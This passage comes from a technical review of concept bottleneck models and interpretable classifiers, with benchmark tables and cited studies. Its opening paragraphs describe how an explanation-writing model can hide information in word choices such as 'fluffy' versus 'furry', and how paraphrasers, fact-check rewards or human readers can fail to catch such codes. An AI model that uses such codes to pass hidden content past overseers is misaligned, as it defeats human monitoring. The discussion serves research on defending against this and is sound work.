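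A fluency penalty, such as explanation distillation, lets the explanation generator learn from the task without producing nonsense. On the car photos, a moderate penalty (λ = 0.1) improved the text and raised the accuracy of the model with the image side channel from 86.6% to 89.5%. Raising λ to 1 made the text more fluent but reduced accuracy to 87.6%. The penalty keeps the text close to ordinary captions, but fluent text can still contain a code, especially a short one. For example, the generator could encode information by choosing between "fluffy" and "furry", since either word may appear in an ordinary caption.

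Developers can disrupt such a code by having another model paraphrase every text before the head reads it. If they do this during training as well as in use, the writer gains little from choosing particular synonyms. However, exact wording sometimes matters. A paraphraser that turns both "buff" and "tawny" into "light brown" may erase the difference between two species. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (2026) raises the same concern that weak paraphrasers might miss important content, and adds that a more capable one might cooperate with the writer. Paraphrasing also leaves false statements in place, and it doesn't help when the writer has already decided on the answer, because a phrase such as "wolf-like face" keeps its meaning when reworded.

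To reduce false statements, Bazzani and Mossing had another language model check the writer's claims against the input, rewarding true ones and penalising false ones. The writer then made fewer false claims. When they used this reward throughout training, the text became vague and full of hedges, since vague claims are less likely to be wrong, so they added it only for the last 50 rounds. Dingeto instead trained the model under study so that chosen facts would be easy to read from its activations. The codes then disappeared in the artificial scenes, but in a small real language model, a new writer still described the chosen content correctly less than half the time.

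The most direct protection against codes is to use a person as the head, as in imitative generalisation. If that person reads "fluffy" and "furry" as synonyms, training the writer to help them doesn't reward it for using the choice between the two words as a code. One drawback is the time people would spend reading. A model that imitates people's answers could do most of the reading instead, but it would have to ignore the same codes that people ignore.

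People also lack knowledge that a trained head acquires. Someone who has never heard of a yellow-bellied flycatcher can't name it from an accurate description of a small green and yellow bird. The writer would have to add what distinguishes the species or suggest the answer, and the person would then be trusting the writer's decision. Even an expert has to look at the photo to tell whether the writer saw a wolf-like face or assumed one.

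## Hypotheses about a whole dataset written in words

Each explanation from Yamaguchi and Nishida's model describes one photo, whereas "a husky is a large, fluffy dog that looks like a wolf" is a rule for all the photos. A person can judge this rule without looking at any of them, as a prior judgment requires, so it is much closer to the z of imitative generalisation.

To use rules like this, a computer has to find a good one among all the sentences it could write, and something has to apply the rule to each photo.

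### Learning with latent language

Andreas, Klein and Levine (2017), in *Learning with Latent Language*, treated the search for a sentence as a way to train a classifier. Their method has four steps:

1. One network, the interpreter, learns from thousands of practice tasks that come with descriptions. It takes a description and an input and produces an answer, such as the probability that a picture shows "a blue shape near a yellow triangle".
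2. Another network, the proposer, learns from the same practice tasks to write a description when it receives only the examples.
3. For a new task without a description, the proposer writes a number of candidates. The interpreter tries each one on the examples, and the system keeps the description w with the smallest total error, Σ Loss(f(x; w), y), where f is the interpreter.
4. The interpreter applies that description to new inputs.

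The proposer makes up for the missing gradient by starting the search from sentences that are likely to fit.

In one set of tasks, the system received four pictures of a concept and had to classify whether a fifth showed it too. In another, it received five words altered by a hidden rule and had to apply the same rule to a sixth.

| Method | Pictures | Words |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing, or leaving the word unchanged | 50% | 18% |
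| Separate numerical parameters for each task | 59% | 50% |
| Network that averages the examples | 64% | 62% |
| Latent language | 70% | 76% |

Another test of the method was a treasure hunt in which the treasure always lay in the same position relative to some landmark. The system generated its own instructions, tested them, kept the ones that earned the most reward and then fine-tuned its behaviour. It learned faster than systems without language, but after fine-tuning the instructions no longer fully specified what it did.

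In the picture tasks, the predictions were often right even though the descriptions rarely matched the true rule. Sometimes a different description was equally good, and sometimes a partial one was enough to rule out the wrong answer. Wrong descriptions still reduced accuracy, which rose from 70% to 78% when the interpreter received the true description.

On the altered words, however, the system was more accurate with its own descriptions than with people's (80% against 75% on the validation tasks). Andreas and colleagues suggest that people's descriptions were sometimes poor, and a few people wrote only that they had no idea. Another possible reason is that the search picks whatever wording the interpreter handles well, even if a person would understand it differently. The system tried 100 descriptions for each task, and its accuracy was 66% when it tried only one.

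### Adding a prior

In *Human-like Few-Shot Learning via Bayesian Reasoning over Natural Language*, Ellis (2023) points out that latent language searches for the single description that fits best, without weighing how plausible it is.

Ellis added a prior and tested the result on the number game. Participants see a few numbers, such as 16, 8, 2 and 64, and judge which other numbers up to 100 belong with them. In his system, a language model proposes up to 100 rules in words, such as "powers of two", and translates each into a short program that lists the matching numbers. The system weights each rule in proportion to its prior times its likelihood.

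The likelihood assumes that someone drew the examples at random from the numbers the rule covers, with a small allowance for errors. Up to 100, there are 7 powers of two and 50 even numbers. Without the allowance, the four examples have a probability of (1/7)⁴ under "powers of two" and (1/50)⁴ under "even numbers", which makes them about 2,600 times as likely under the narrower rule. A broad rule can therefore be true of every example and still have a low likelihood.

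Ellis fitted the prior to people's judgments. A network turned each rule into 384 values that summarise its meaning, and training adjusted a weight for each value until the system's predictions matched the average ratings of eight participants. The system predicted unseen ratings more accurately with this prior than with one based on the probability a language model assigns to each rule. But the participants rated numbers and never saw the rules, whereas imitative generalisation would ask people about the rules directly. Ellis also limits his claims to abstract concepts and excludes those that depend on perception, such as "dog".

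*Induction and Inquiry via Probabilistic Reasoning over Language and Code* (Piriyakulkij, Acquaviva and colleagues, 2026) extended this approach to examples that arrive one at a time. Each hypothesis is a sentence paired with a program, and a language model revises the hypotheses after every example. On 250 puzzles about lists of numbers, the system predicted human performance more accurately than an earlier system that searched up to 500,000 programs, even though the new system considered only five proposals at a time. Its prior favours short sentences, which works well for number puzzles but is a poor substitute for human judgment about dogs, because "a husky is a dog on snow" is shorter than any good description of a husky.

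### Using gradients to find words

In *Explaining Datasets in Words*, Zhong, Wang and colleagues (2024) found a way to use gradients in the search for predicates, which are phrases that are true or false of an input, such as "discusses COVID". A language model returns 1 or 0 for each predicate on each text, and numerical weights combine the results. For text classification, this is a concept bottleneck model with a linear head and hard concepts, except that training also has to find the concepts.

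The method first replaces each predicate with a list of numbers, a step called continuous relaxation. An existing network has turned each text into a list of numbers too, called an embedding, so that texts with similar meanings have similar embeddings. Multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the results gives a score for how well the text fits the predicate. The score changes smoothly with the predicate's numbers, so gradient descent can adjust them to improve it.

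A language model then turns the numbers back into words. It receives a sample of texts sorted by score and proposes predicates that could explain why some texts come later in the order. The system keeps the five proposals whose yes-or-no answers agree best with the scores. After this first conversion, the system repeatedly picks the least useful predicate, relaxes it into numbers again while leaving the others in words, and replaces it with the best new proposal.

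To test this, the researchers grouped texts from five collections with known topics and compared the groups with those topics using the F1 score, where 1 means a perfect match.

| Method | Average F1 |
|---|---|
| K-means, which groups embeddings without using words | 0.65 |
| One conversion into words | 0.53 |
| Repeated conversion, without the relaxation | 0.56 |
| Full method | 0.64 |

The first conversion into words scores 0.12 lower than K-means, and repeating the conversion recovers almost all of that difference. K-means is only a rough guide to how well the relaxed predicates would do by themselves, because the researchers did not report a score for them.

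The average hides some large errors. These are examples from one collection, DBpedia:

| True topic | Predicate found | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Artist | Music | 0.37 |
| Animal | A specific species of plant or animal | 0.65 |
| Plant | A specific species of plant or animal | 0.68 |
| Athlete | Sports | 0.98 |

"Music" is a poor substitute for "artist", as its low score indicates. "Sports" and "athlete" also differ in meaning, since a text about a stadium concerns sports but not an athlete. But in this collection they pick out nearly the same texts, so the data provide little basis for correcting the choice of word. Similarly, if the relaxed predicate gives high scores to exactly the husky photos, a language model that sees the sorted photos could equally well propose "looks wolf-like" or "stands on snow".

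### Concepts that a language model finds and scores

*Interpretable-by-Design Text Understanding with Iteratively Generated Concept Bottleneck* (Ludan, Lyu and colleagues, 2023) introduced Text Bottleneck Models. Despite the name, the model's head receives concept scores, not free text. GPT-4 looks at texts that the current model gets wrong and proposes a concept that would tell them apart. For example, two restaurant reviewers may both praise the food and the atmosphere but give different star ratings because one complains about a limited menu. GPT-4 might then propose "menu variety", with a question to ask about each review and a guide to the possible answers. It answers the question for each text, and the system converts the answers to +1, 0 or −1 for a linear head. The concept stays if it improves the predictions enough. After 30 rounds, the model has at most 30 concepts.

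With about 250 training texts per task, Text Bottleneck Models averaged 89.6% accuracy on three sentiment tasks, almost the same as a fine-tuned GPT-3.5 (90.0%). On six other tasks, they averaged 74.5%, compared with 82.3% for GPT-3.5. The gap was widest for detecting fake news (75.5% against 95.0%). Ludan and colleagues suggest that such tasks don't split easily into concepts whose contributions a linear head can add up.

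The concept list can reveal when a model relies on a shortcut. On sentence pairs like those in e-SNLI, some concepts concerned only one sentence, such as whether the second sentence was true. A reader can object to these concepts because whether one sentence follows from another depends on both. Researchers already knew that the data allowed this shortcut. A reader could object to "stands on snow" in the same way.

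Three of the researchers also rated the concepts for six of the tasks. They judged a quarter of the concepts redundant and found that 15% repeated the question the task was meant to answer. They call this leakage, although the name of such a concept makes clear what it measures. The head is then easy to read but explains very little, because GPT-4 has already given the answer.

Text Bottleneck Models need many language-model calls because GPT-4 has to answer a separate question for every concept in every new text. Labelling 560,000 training texts for 476 concepts would alone take 266,560,000 calls. Sun, Oikarinen and colleagues (2024) give this figure in *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models* to explain why they chose a design that scores texts without these calls. As in the label-free design for photos, ChatGPT lists concepts for each class, and a small network scores every text by how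 similar its embedding is to that of each concept. A new text then needs only one pass through the trained model. Scoring their largest collections took about 1.6 hours, whereas labelling just 1,000 texts per collection with a language model took 8.8 hours.

| Model | Film reviews | Yelp reviews | News | DBpedia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity scores | 90.1% | 93.1% | 90.1% | 98.3% |
| Similarity scores after correction | 94.1% | 98.1% | 94.5% | 99.3% |
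| Labels from a language model, 1,000 texts | 92.7% | 95.3% | 89.7% | 98.4% |
| Ordinary network | 94.6% | 97.8% | 95.1% | 99.2% |

Without the correction, the cheap scores led to lower accuracy than the expensive labels on three of the four collections. With it, the model matched the ordinary network, but the correction uses each training text's correct class. It sets a concept's score to zero if ChatGPT listed that concept under a different class. With dog photos, for example, if ChatGPT had listed "fluffy coat" only under Samoyeds, the correction would set that score to zero for every husky, even those with fluffy coats. The concept layer therefore learns partly to recognise the class.

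Sun and colleagues asked people how well each concept's name matched the texts with the highest values for that concept. This test could not detect texts that fit the name but had a value of zero.

Later designs also avoid calls to large models. Bhan, Choho and colleagues (2025) use a small language model to create the concept labels and keep adding concepts that are important and identifiable. Zheng, Liu and Chen (2026), in *Adaptive Concept Discovery for Interpretable Few-Shot Text Classification*, predict from the similarity between a text and each concept, without training a separate model to predict the concepts.

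### Language models as a source of plausible concepts

Feng, Kothari and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian Concept Bottleneck Models with LLM Priors*, use a language model's general knowledge as the prior over concepts. Their model has a few concepts, often about five, and a linear head. The search removes one concept at a time and prompts the language model for replacements. The prompt summarizes a random half of the training data by listing the phrases that best predict what the remaining concepts miss.

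The other half of the data then tests the replacement. The search accepts it with probability

min(1, P(held-out answers | new concepts) / P(held-out answers | old concepts)).

If the new concept makes the held-out answers twice as likely, it always replaces the old one. If it makes them a quarter as likely, it still has a 25% chance of replacing it, which helps the search explore. The language model sees only part of the data because it would mostly propose irrelevant concepts if it saw none, and there would be nothing left to check its proposals against if it saw everything.

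The system produces a collection of models and averages their predictions, so it expresses uncertainty, as Barnes wanted z to do. In one medical task, "history of drug use" appeared in 76% of the models.

Feng and colleagues tested the method on photos of related bird species without telling the language model that the labels were species. Average accuracy was 68.0%, compared with 65.8% for a model with human-labelled concepts and 66.4% for an ordinary network. These differences are well within the margin of error, and the ordinary network had very few photos to learn from. In the medical task, predicting which heart failure patients would return to hospital, four clinicians rated the relevance of the concepts from 1 to 3. The method's concepts averaged 2.5, and no other method scored above 2.1. These ratings resemble prior judgments about single concepts, but they don't cover the weights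 that combine the concepts.

The researchers prove that, given enough data and some technical conditions, the search settles on the concepts that predict best, even if the language model's prior is poor. The proof assumes that all the data come from the same source. If "stands on snow" predicts the training labels as well as "looks wolf-like", both count as correct, and which one appears depends on what the language model tends to propose. The model may well propose the sensible concept more often because it learned from human writing, but that tendency is still a network's prior rather than a person's.

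### Recent searches for readable rules

Several systems from 2025 and 2026 search for complete rules written in words. In *RLIE* (2025), a language model proposes rules and judges whether each one applies to an input, and a linear model learns a weight for each rule. When the researchers gave the rules and weights to a language model and asked it to make the prediction, results were mixed or worse. Readable weights therefore don't guarantee that a language model will follow them.

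*Structured Prompt Optimization Advances Globally and Locally Interpretable Learning from Complex Text* (2026) describes a method that revises a rulebook using its errors. If a rule leads to a wrong label, one language model suggests exceptions and another rewrites the rule. If no rule applies and the default label is wrong, the models write a new rule. The search then selects the best subset of all the rules written so far. *Evolving LLM-Generated Features for Interpretable Classification* (2026) describes a similar search over feature descriptions, using classification errors and the effect of removing each feature as feedback. Because the features were readable, the researchers could trace a failure that affected one class.

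*Coding LLMs Can Be Harnessed to Learn Interpretable Models from Data* (2026) uses a language model to write the rules as computer code. Given the same data and constraints, the model wrote better rules than a conventional search found, and much better ones on text. Anyone who can program can read both the rule and the exact procedure for applying it.

### Three rules for huskies

To see how fit and plausibility work together, suppose that in a set of 40 training photos, every husky stands on snow and no other dog does. A search has found three rules. A person who follows a rule assigns a probability of 0.95 to the answer it leads to and 0.05 to the other. The fit is the sum of the natural logarithms of the probabilities assigned to the correct answers. The plausibility scores are invented.

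| A husky is... | Photos right | Fit | Plausibility | Log of plausibility | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a dog with pointed ears | 34 | −19.7 | 0.2 | −1.6 | −21.3 |
| a dog standing on snow | 40 | −2.1 | 0.001 | −6.9 | −9.0 |
| a fluffy dog that looks wolf-like | 39 | −5.0 | 0.1 | −2.3 | −7.3 |

Latent language would choose the snow rule, which fits best. The pointed-ears rule is the most plausible, although many other breeds have pointed ears. The wolf-like-dog rule has the highest total, but only narrowly. It fails on one husky whose face is in shadow, and if it failed on a second photo, its total would drop to −10.2 and the snow rule would have the highest total.

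### The model that applies the rule

These scores assume that a person decides whether each dog looks wolf-like, but in the systems described above, a trained model usually does this. Suppose the model was trained on many pictures of wolves in winter, so it is more likely to answer "yes" when there is snow. It then also answers "yes" for the husky with its face in shadow. The wolf-like rule now gets all 40 photos right, and its total rises to −4.4. The mistake makes a sensible rule look even better, and the rule's wording doesn't reveal it. The same model may answer "no" for a husky on a lawn.

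This is the encoder problem of concept bottleneck models in another form. Like the frozen caption writer, an existing language model can't learn a code from the husky labels. But the search tries many wordings and keeps those that work, so it could select "looks at home in the Arctic", which a person might take to describe the dog and the model might apply to the background.

Ludan and colleagues measured how far a model's answers can differ from people's by asking crowd workers the same questions that GPT-4 had answered about each text. The median correlation between the two sets of scores was 0.81 for restaurant reviews but only 0.32 for fake news. One of the fake news concepts was whether the facts in an article could be checked, which GPT-4 judged without access to any outside source.

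Rules written as code avoid this problem for numbers and tables, since anyone can run the program to see which cases match. But in Piriyakulkij and colleagues' shopping assistant, a language model had to judge whether a product matched a customer's answer to a question, because no program could generally express this. A short program also can't test whether something "looks wolf-like". A longer rule could replace that phrase with "has a long muzzle and slanted eyes", but a model would still have to decide what counts as a long muzzle.

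## Incomplete concepts and the loss of accuracy on hard tasks

Even if every detector correctly detected the concept it was named after, a bottleneck model could fail because its list of concepts was incomplete. Alaskan malamutes, another breed of sled dog, share huskies' fluffy coats, pointed ears and wolf-like faces, but many huskies have blue eyes, while malamutes have brown ones. A model with only those three concepts can't use this difference, even when the photo clearly shows the eyes.

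Concepts are incomplete if the input contains information about the answer that the true concept values lack. Espinosa Zarlenga expresses completeness as a conditional mutual information close to zero, so a list is incomplete when

I(Y; X | C) > 0,

where X is the input, C the true concept values and Y the answer. This is how much the photo reduces uncertainty about the answer for someone who already knows every concept value. If half the dogs with these three traits are huskies and half are malamutes, and the eyes always settle the question, the photo adds 1 bit for each such dog. If the photos were too blurred to show the eyes, they would add nothing. The model would make just as many mistakes, but a longer list of concepts wouldn't help.

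### How incompleteness limits accuracy

With nothing but the true concept values, the best a head can do is give the most common answer for each combination of values. Its accuracy is then

Σ P(c) × max P(y | c),

where the sum runs over all combinations c and the maximum is over all answers y. For two equally common breeds with identical values, this gives 50%. For five, it gives 20%.

The number of concepts also limits accuracy. Seven yes-or-no concepts allow 2⁷ = 128 combinations, so at most 128 of 200 bird species can have their own combination. If the species are equally common, accuracy can't exceed 128/200, or 64%. Eight concepts allow 256 combinations, which is enough only if nearly every concept splits the species in half and none repeats information from the others. Real concepts are much less efficient. For example, "has a beak" is true of every bird, and "has dark wings" adds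 nothing if we already know that the bird has black wings.

A complete list of concepts can also be useless to a reader. Someone could number the bird species from 1 to 200, write each number in binary and use the eight digits as concepts. The digits would identify every species but would not describe what the birds look like.

The ceiling applies only to models that use concept values in their ordinary sense. A leaky model can exceed it, but a person who reads the values in that sense can't. The model by Mahinpei and colleagues exceeded it when its values for two numbers also carried information about a third. In imitative generalisation, each photo of a husky or malamute would lower the incomplete hypothesis's log-likelihood by ln 2, or 0.69, compared with a hypothesis that always told the breeds apart. After a hundred such photos, people would have to find the incomplete hypothesis about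 10³⁰ times as plausible for it to win.

### Fewer concepts for the same birds

Espinosa Zarlenga measured the effect by training models on the bird photos with different numbers of attributes. The 112 attributes fall into 28 groups, such as wing colour and size. For most of his experiments he kept seven random groups, containing 22 attributes. With these, an independently trained model identified 47.6% of the birds. The independent model of Koh and colleagues identified 76.0% with all 112 attributes, but it used a different network, so the difference is only a rough estimate of the effect of the missing attributes. A model with the same 22 attributes and a side channel reached 73.3%, which shows that the photos contained much of the missing information.

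Independently trained models lost more accuracy than the others as the list got shorter, because their heads never learn to use leaked information. If beak shape is not on the list, an independent model has to predict without it, whereas a joint model can encode some of that information in its value for "black wings". The joint model then loses less accuracy, but a person reading the list can't see the extra information. The accuracy of independent models is therefore a better measure of how much the named concepts contribute, although detector errors lower it too.

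### Why the bird photos flatter bottleneck models

The full list of bird attributes is complete because all birds of a species share the same attribute labels, so anyone who knows a bird's attributes can look up its species. Labels are rarely shared this way elsewhere.

Suppose two species differ only in the colour of their legs, and the legs are hidden in 40% of the photos. If each concept is labelled once per species, the true concept values separate the two species even in those photos. If annotators instead recorded only what each photo shows, the values would separate the species in 60% of the photos and leave a 50% chance of guessing correctly in the rest, so accuracy would be 80%.

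Results on these photos have strongly influenced the field's view of bottleneck models. Skirzyński and colleagues counted 123 papers on concept bottleneck models since 2020. Of these, 72 used the bird photos and 22 used the next most popular dataset. They also point out that some of the bird labels are wrong, missing or subjective, and that correcting a bird's attributes has no clear practical purpose.

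### Concepts that vary from case to case

In most practical tasks, two cases with the same answer can have different concept values. For example, one patient may have bone spurs while another with the same grade of arthritis does not. The same is true of the fictional robots of Skirzyński and colleagues, and the rule that sorts them shows which concepts a complete list needs.

One of the relevant concepts is whether a robot's feet are pointed or flat. There are five pointed foot shapes and five flat ones, but the training sample contained only six of the ten. The researchers compared the seven concepts in the true rule with a list of twelve that annotators might write down after looking at the sample. The longer list had a separate concept for each of the six foot shapes instead of one for "pointed feet". About 40% of the test robots had a foot shape that was not in the sample, so all six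 foot concepts were false for them.

| Concept list | No corrections | All concepts corrected | Corrected, familiar feet | Corrected, unfamiliar feet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 from the true rule | 84.5% | 92.0% | 93% | 91% |
| 12 from the sample | 77.6% | 85.7% | 92% | 77% |

An ordinary network was right 88% of the time. The bottleneck model with the true list was more accurate than this once its concepts were correct. With the list from the sample, it remained less accurate than the ordinary network even after someone had corrected every concept, because corrections can't add concepts missing from the list. Three designs that pass extra information from the image to the head also didn't beat the ordinary network with this list.

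The longer list was less complete, but nobody could have discovered this from the training robots. Among the six familiar shapes, knowing the exact shape also tells you whether the foot is pointed, so the two lists worked almost equally well. The gap appeared only on robots with new shapes. A list can therefore be complete on the training data and incomplete after a distribution shift, even if every detector is perfect.

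When the list of concepts is complete, a bottleneck can make a hard task easier. The same paper describes a test in which models check filled-in Sudoku boards. The 27 concepts are whether each row, column and block contains every digit once, and a board is valid only if all 27 are true. The models could decline to answer, but had to be right on 99% of the boards they judged. Without help, the four concept-based designs judged between 53% and 80% of the clearly drawn boards, while the ordinary network judged about 3%. The researchers suggest that the ordinary network struggled because it had to learn the whole rule at once, while the bottleneck models learned to check each row, column and block separately.

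However, each added concept is another chance to make a mistake. If each detector is wrong 1% of the time and errors are independent, the chance of at least one error among 27 concepts is 1 − 0.99²⁷, or 24%. At an error rate of 3%, it is 56%. Lowering the image resolution made each detector only a few points less accurate, but it raised the share of boards with at least one wrong concept from a quarter to more than half. Low accuracy can therefore result from detector errors rather than incomplete concepts.

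### The gap on large collections of photos

Most large photo collections have no agreed vocabulary for describing their images. One collection with 717 kinds of scene includes the attributes "moist" and "mostly horizontal components", which two people could easily judge differently. Developers usually ask a language model for the concepts because there is no standard list to use.

Yang and colleagues claimed in 2022 that models built this way were about as accurate as ordinary ones. They compared theirs with a linear classifier trained directly on the numbers that CLIP produces for each photo, known as its features. These are the average accuracies over their eleven datasets:

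| Training photos per class | Bottleneck | Linear classifier on features |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63.4% | 51.7% |
| 2 | 68.1% | 65.1% |
| 4 | 72.1% | 72.3% |
| 8 | 76.2% | 77.4% |
| 16 | 79.1% | 81.5% |
| All | 85.7% | 87.4% |

The bottleneck was far more accurate than the linear classifier with one photo per class, partly because its head started with higher weights between each class and the phrases GPT-3 had written for that class, so it had information about the classes before training. The linear classifier had to learn everything from the photos, and it overtook the bottleneck once there were enough of them. In this experiment the concepts worked like a prior, which is most useful when data are scarce.

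Tapli and colleagues found wider gaps when they used a non-linear encoder, which makes it harder for a model to bypass its concepts. With features from ResNet-50, an older image network, the linear classifier reached 91.3% on photos from 100 ImageNet classes, while the bottleneck model reached 82.3%. On Places365, a collection of scenes, they reached 47.3% and 33.6%. Also training the bottleneck model's head to imitate the linear classifier's outputs, a method called distillation, raised its accuracy to 85.5% on ImageNet and 35.4% on Places365. Distillation adds no concepts, so poor training of the head must have caused some of the original loss. The researchers caution that the distilled models still need testing for leakage.

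The table shows accuracy on the 100 ImageNet classes with newer encoders and with different models, including SAIL and SigLIP, for scoring how well each concept fits a photo. The concepts are the same throughout.

| Encoder | Linear classifier | Bottleneck scored by SAIL | Bottleneck scored by SigLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet | 91.3% | 85.6% | 90.1% |
| DINOv2 | 92.7% | 89.3% | 91.7% |
| Franca | 94.1% | 88.4% | 93.7% |
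| Perception Encoder | 96.6% | 93.6% | 96.1% |

Changing the scoring model from SAIL to SigLIP while keeping the same concepts removed most of the gap for every encoder, leaving between 0.4 and 1.2 points. This weakens Espinosa Zarlenga's inference that automatically built models are less accurate because their concepts lack information, since poor scoring of adequate concepts can also lower accuracy. But SigLIP's scores may also carry more information that is unrelated to the concepts' names. The test with random strings, which still gave about 60% accuracy, used ResNet and SAIL, so it doesn't show how much of the 96.1% depends on what the concepts mean.

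Concepts can suit a collection of photos without being complete. Tapli and colleagues propose checking a concept list before training by measuring whether a few concepts stand out for each class. They convert the 100 highest concept scores for a class into shares that add up to 1 and calculate the entropy, this time with natural logarithms. Equal shares would give an entropy of ln 100, or 4.61. The entropy was 2.89 for the scene concepts, 3.74 for the ImageNet concepts and 4.38 for the human-made bird attributes, while random strings scored about 4.57. By this measure, the scene concepts were the best list and the bird attributes were barely better than random strings. The measure can reveal irrelevant concepts but not missing ones, since the scene models lost the most accuracy and the bird attributes are complete by construction.

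Tapli and colleagues' best models reached 81.6% accuracy on ImageNet's 1,000 classes and 54.6% on Places365. The 2023 label-free design had reached 72.0% and 43.7%, but with older encoders, so these figures don't show how much the bottleneck itself has improved.

### The same accuracy with random words

On ImageNet, the accuracy gap has almost closed in at least one comparison. In *Concept Flow Models*, Wang and Paschke (2026) gave several bottleneck models 1,000 concepts for the 1,000 classes. Yang and colleagues' design reached 72.9%, compared with 73.0% for a linear classifier on the same features.

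When they replaced the concepts with phrases of one to five words drawn at random from an English word list, such as "river bright stone", accuracy was 72.8%. The table shows this comparison for all six datasets.

| Photos | Number of concepts | Random phrases | Chosen concepts | Linear classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 60 | 89.2% | 90.9% | 94.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | 200 | 68.5% | 71.0% | 77.5% |
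| Human actions | 202 | 79.2% | 84.6% | 95.0% |
| Birds | 400 | 52.2% | 65.1% | 71.7% |
| Small ImageNet images | 400 | 68.8% | 69.9% | 75.3% |
| ImageNet | 1,000 | 72.8% | 72.9% | 73.0% |

A small example shows why random phrases can work. Suppose a photo's features are two numbers, f for fluffiness and s for snow, and a model scores the photo against two nonsense phrases, giving p = f + s and q = f − s. Neither score measures anything a person would recognise, but (p + q)/2 = f. A linear head with a weight of ½ on each score can therefore use fluffiness as well as if it had been on the concept list.

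These experiments use 512 features instead of two. Each phrase gives one equation for the features, and 512 independent equations are enough to recover them all. The ImageNet model used 1,000 phrases, so it had more equations than it needed. Wang and Paschke state the general proposition that if a linear classifier can separate the classes using d features, it can very probably still separate them using random concepts, once the number of concepts is proportional to d. Yan and colleagues in 2023 and Shang and colleagues in 2024 had already found that models with random concepts kept their accuracy as the number of concepts approached the number of features.

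Far fewer phrases are enough when there are few classes. On CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, eight random phrases gave 63.5% accuracy, 32 gave 84.0% and 128 gave 91.3%.

Chosen concepts did help with actions and especially with birds, where they added 13 points. But this comparison also overstates the value of meaning, because the method selects concepts that separate the classes in the training data, while the random phrases were not selected this way. Another experiment by Wang and Paschke roughly separates the two effects. Their model sorts photos through a tree of decisions, first into broad groups such as animals and vehicles and then into narrower ones, with separate concepts for each decision. On the birds, it reached 47.1% accuracy with random phrases, 57.5% with meaningful concepts picked at random and 65.8% with meaningful concepts selected on the training data. Meaning added about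 10 points and selection about 8. On CIFAR-10, the figures were 76.5%, 81.3% and 92.3%, so selection mattered more than meaning.

### Comparing models with few concepts per class

If hundreds of concepts let a head reconstruct the features, one remedy is to allow it only a few. Srivastava, Yan and Weng proposed in 2024 comparing models at the same number of effective concepts, the average number a model uses to predict each class. A head can't recover 512 features from five scores, so what each score measures matters more. A class that depends on five concepts is also much easier to read than one that depends on 300.

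Wang and Paschke made this comparison on CIFAR-10, using a penalty that pushes the head's weights to zero. The flat model's concepts come from ConceptNet, a database of everyday knowledge, and every class can use all of them.

| Concepts per class | Flat model | Tree |
|---|---|---|
| No limit (57 for the flat model, 7 for the tree) | 91.4% | 91.7% |
| 5 | 85.9% | 90.7% |
| 3 | 84.4% | 90.6% |

The models looked equally good without a limit, but the flat model lost 7 points when it could use only three concepts per class. Limiting the number of concepts also widened the gap between real concepts and random phrases. Without a penalty, a flat model with random phrases had been only about 2 points behind. One penalty left the ConceptNet model with five concepts per class and 85.9% accuracy, while a similar penalty of the same strength reduced a model with 60 random phrases to 37.3%. The comparison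 isn't exact, because the random model may have ended up with fewer than five concepts per class, but a difference of almost 50 points is hard to explain that way.

However, a limit per class doesn't make the concept scores accurate. The tree correctly classified a photo of bowling, but one high-scoring concept was "colored cue ball markings", which belongs to billiards. For a photo of the weightlifting move "clean and jerk", one was "child-sized cleaning tool", perhaps because of the word "clean".

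### Poor vocabularies or knowledge that words can't carry

One explanation for the remaining losses is that developers have used poor lists of concepts and could write better ones. The robot results support this, since replacing six narrow foot concepts with one broader concept removed the disadvantage. The bird results do too, since meaningful, well-selected concepts recovered most of the accuracy lost with random phrases. If this explanation is right, someone who sees a model confuse huskies with malamutes should add "blue eyes" to the list, and bottleneck models will become more accurate as language models get better at suggesting such additions.

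However, the robots and Sudoku boards can't show that a good list exists for every task, because their designers wrote the rules in words to begin with. Espinosa Zarlenga expects incomplete concepts to remain normal in practice, because labels are expensive and nobody can foresee every concept a future task will need. Automatic methods avoid the cost of labelling, but they work only if someone can put the concepts into words and a model can recognise them, which he thinks rules out many specialised tasks.

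The other explanation is that some of what a network learns has no description of reasonable length. Small examples are the two snake species that Oikarinen and colleagues could not find a concept for, and the aircraft that text alone distinguished less well than image features did. The photos of human actions may be another. Wang and Paschke's tree was 93.7% accurate on them when it used image features directly, close to the 94.5% of an ordinary linear classifier. When about 200 concepts were placed between the features and the tree, accuracy fell to 85.4%, so most of the loss came from the concepts rather than the tree. Wang and Paschke attribute such losses to having too few concepts, but the result is equally consistent with posture and movement being hard to describe.

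Adding concepts until the accuracy gap closes would not show what caused it, because enough random phrases also close it. A better test would extend the list step by step while training the head on true concept values of 0 and 1 and limiting it to a few concepts per class. An equally long list of random phrases, under the same limit, would show how much of the accuracy does not depend on meaning. If accuracy with the real concepts kept rising towards that of an ordinary network while accuracy with the random phrases stayed lower, the original vocabulary would have caused the gap. If accuracy with the real concepts levelled off well below that of an ordinary network, that would suggest the missing information is hard to put into words, although it could also mean that nobody had yet thought of the right concepts.

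## Whether leakage can be made harmless

If nobody can put a missing concept into words, a developer can still let the model carry that information in numbers that people can't read, alongside the numbers they can read and correct. Some researchers consider this harmless as long as correcting the readable numbers still improves the model's answers.

### Hybrid models

A hybrid model adds unnamed units to the bottleneck as a side channel. The named units still learn from people's labels, but the unnamed units have no labels, so the encoder fills them with whatever helps the head predict the answer. In a model that confuses huskies with malamutes, an unnamed unit might encode eye colour.

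A person can read the value of each named concept and, if the head is linear, its weight. The weights of the unnamed units are visible too, but nobody knows what those units represent. An explanation of one photo might list 3 for the wolf-like face, 1.8 for the coat and 2.6 for unit 41. Unit 41 need not correspond to a single trait, and its content can change between training runs, as Mahinpei and colleagues found with their unnamed value.

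*Quantifying the Accuracy–Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models* (Debot and Marra, 2025) distinguishes between reading the values in the bottleneck and reading the function that turns them into an answer. It describes an extreme case in which one unnamed unit already holds the answer and a linear head puts all its weight on that unit. A person can easily read this head but learns only that the answer comes from an unnamed unit. In the opposite case, the side channel is empty and the head is a neural network. Every value then has a name, but a person can't read how the head combines them.

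Unnamed units can also make corrections ineffective. *Concept Embedding Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero and colleagues, 2022) reports that correcting the concepts had little effect on the accuracy of jointly trained hybrid models on photos of birds and faces. A likely reason is that the unnamed units also carry much of the concepts' information about the answer, so the head relies little on the named values.

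### Concept embeddings

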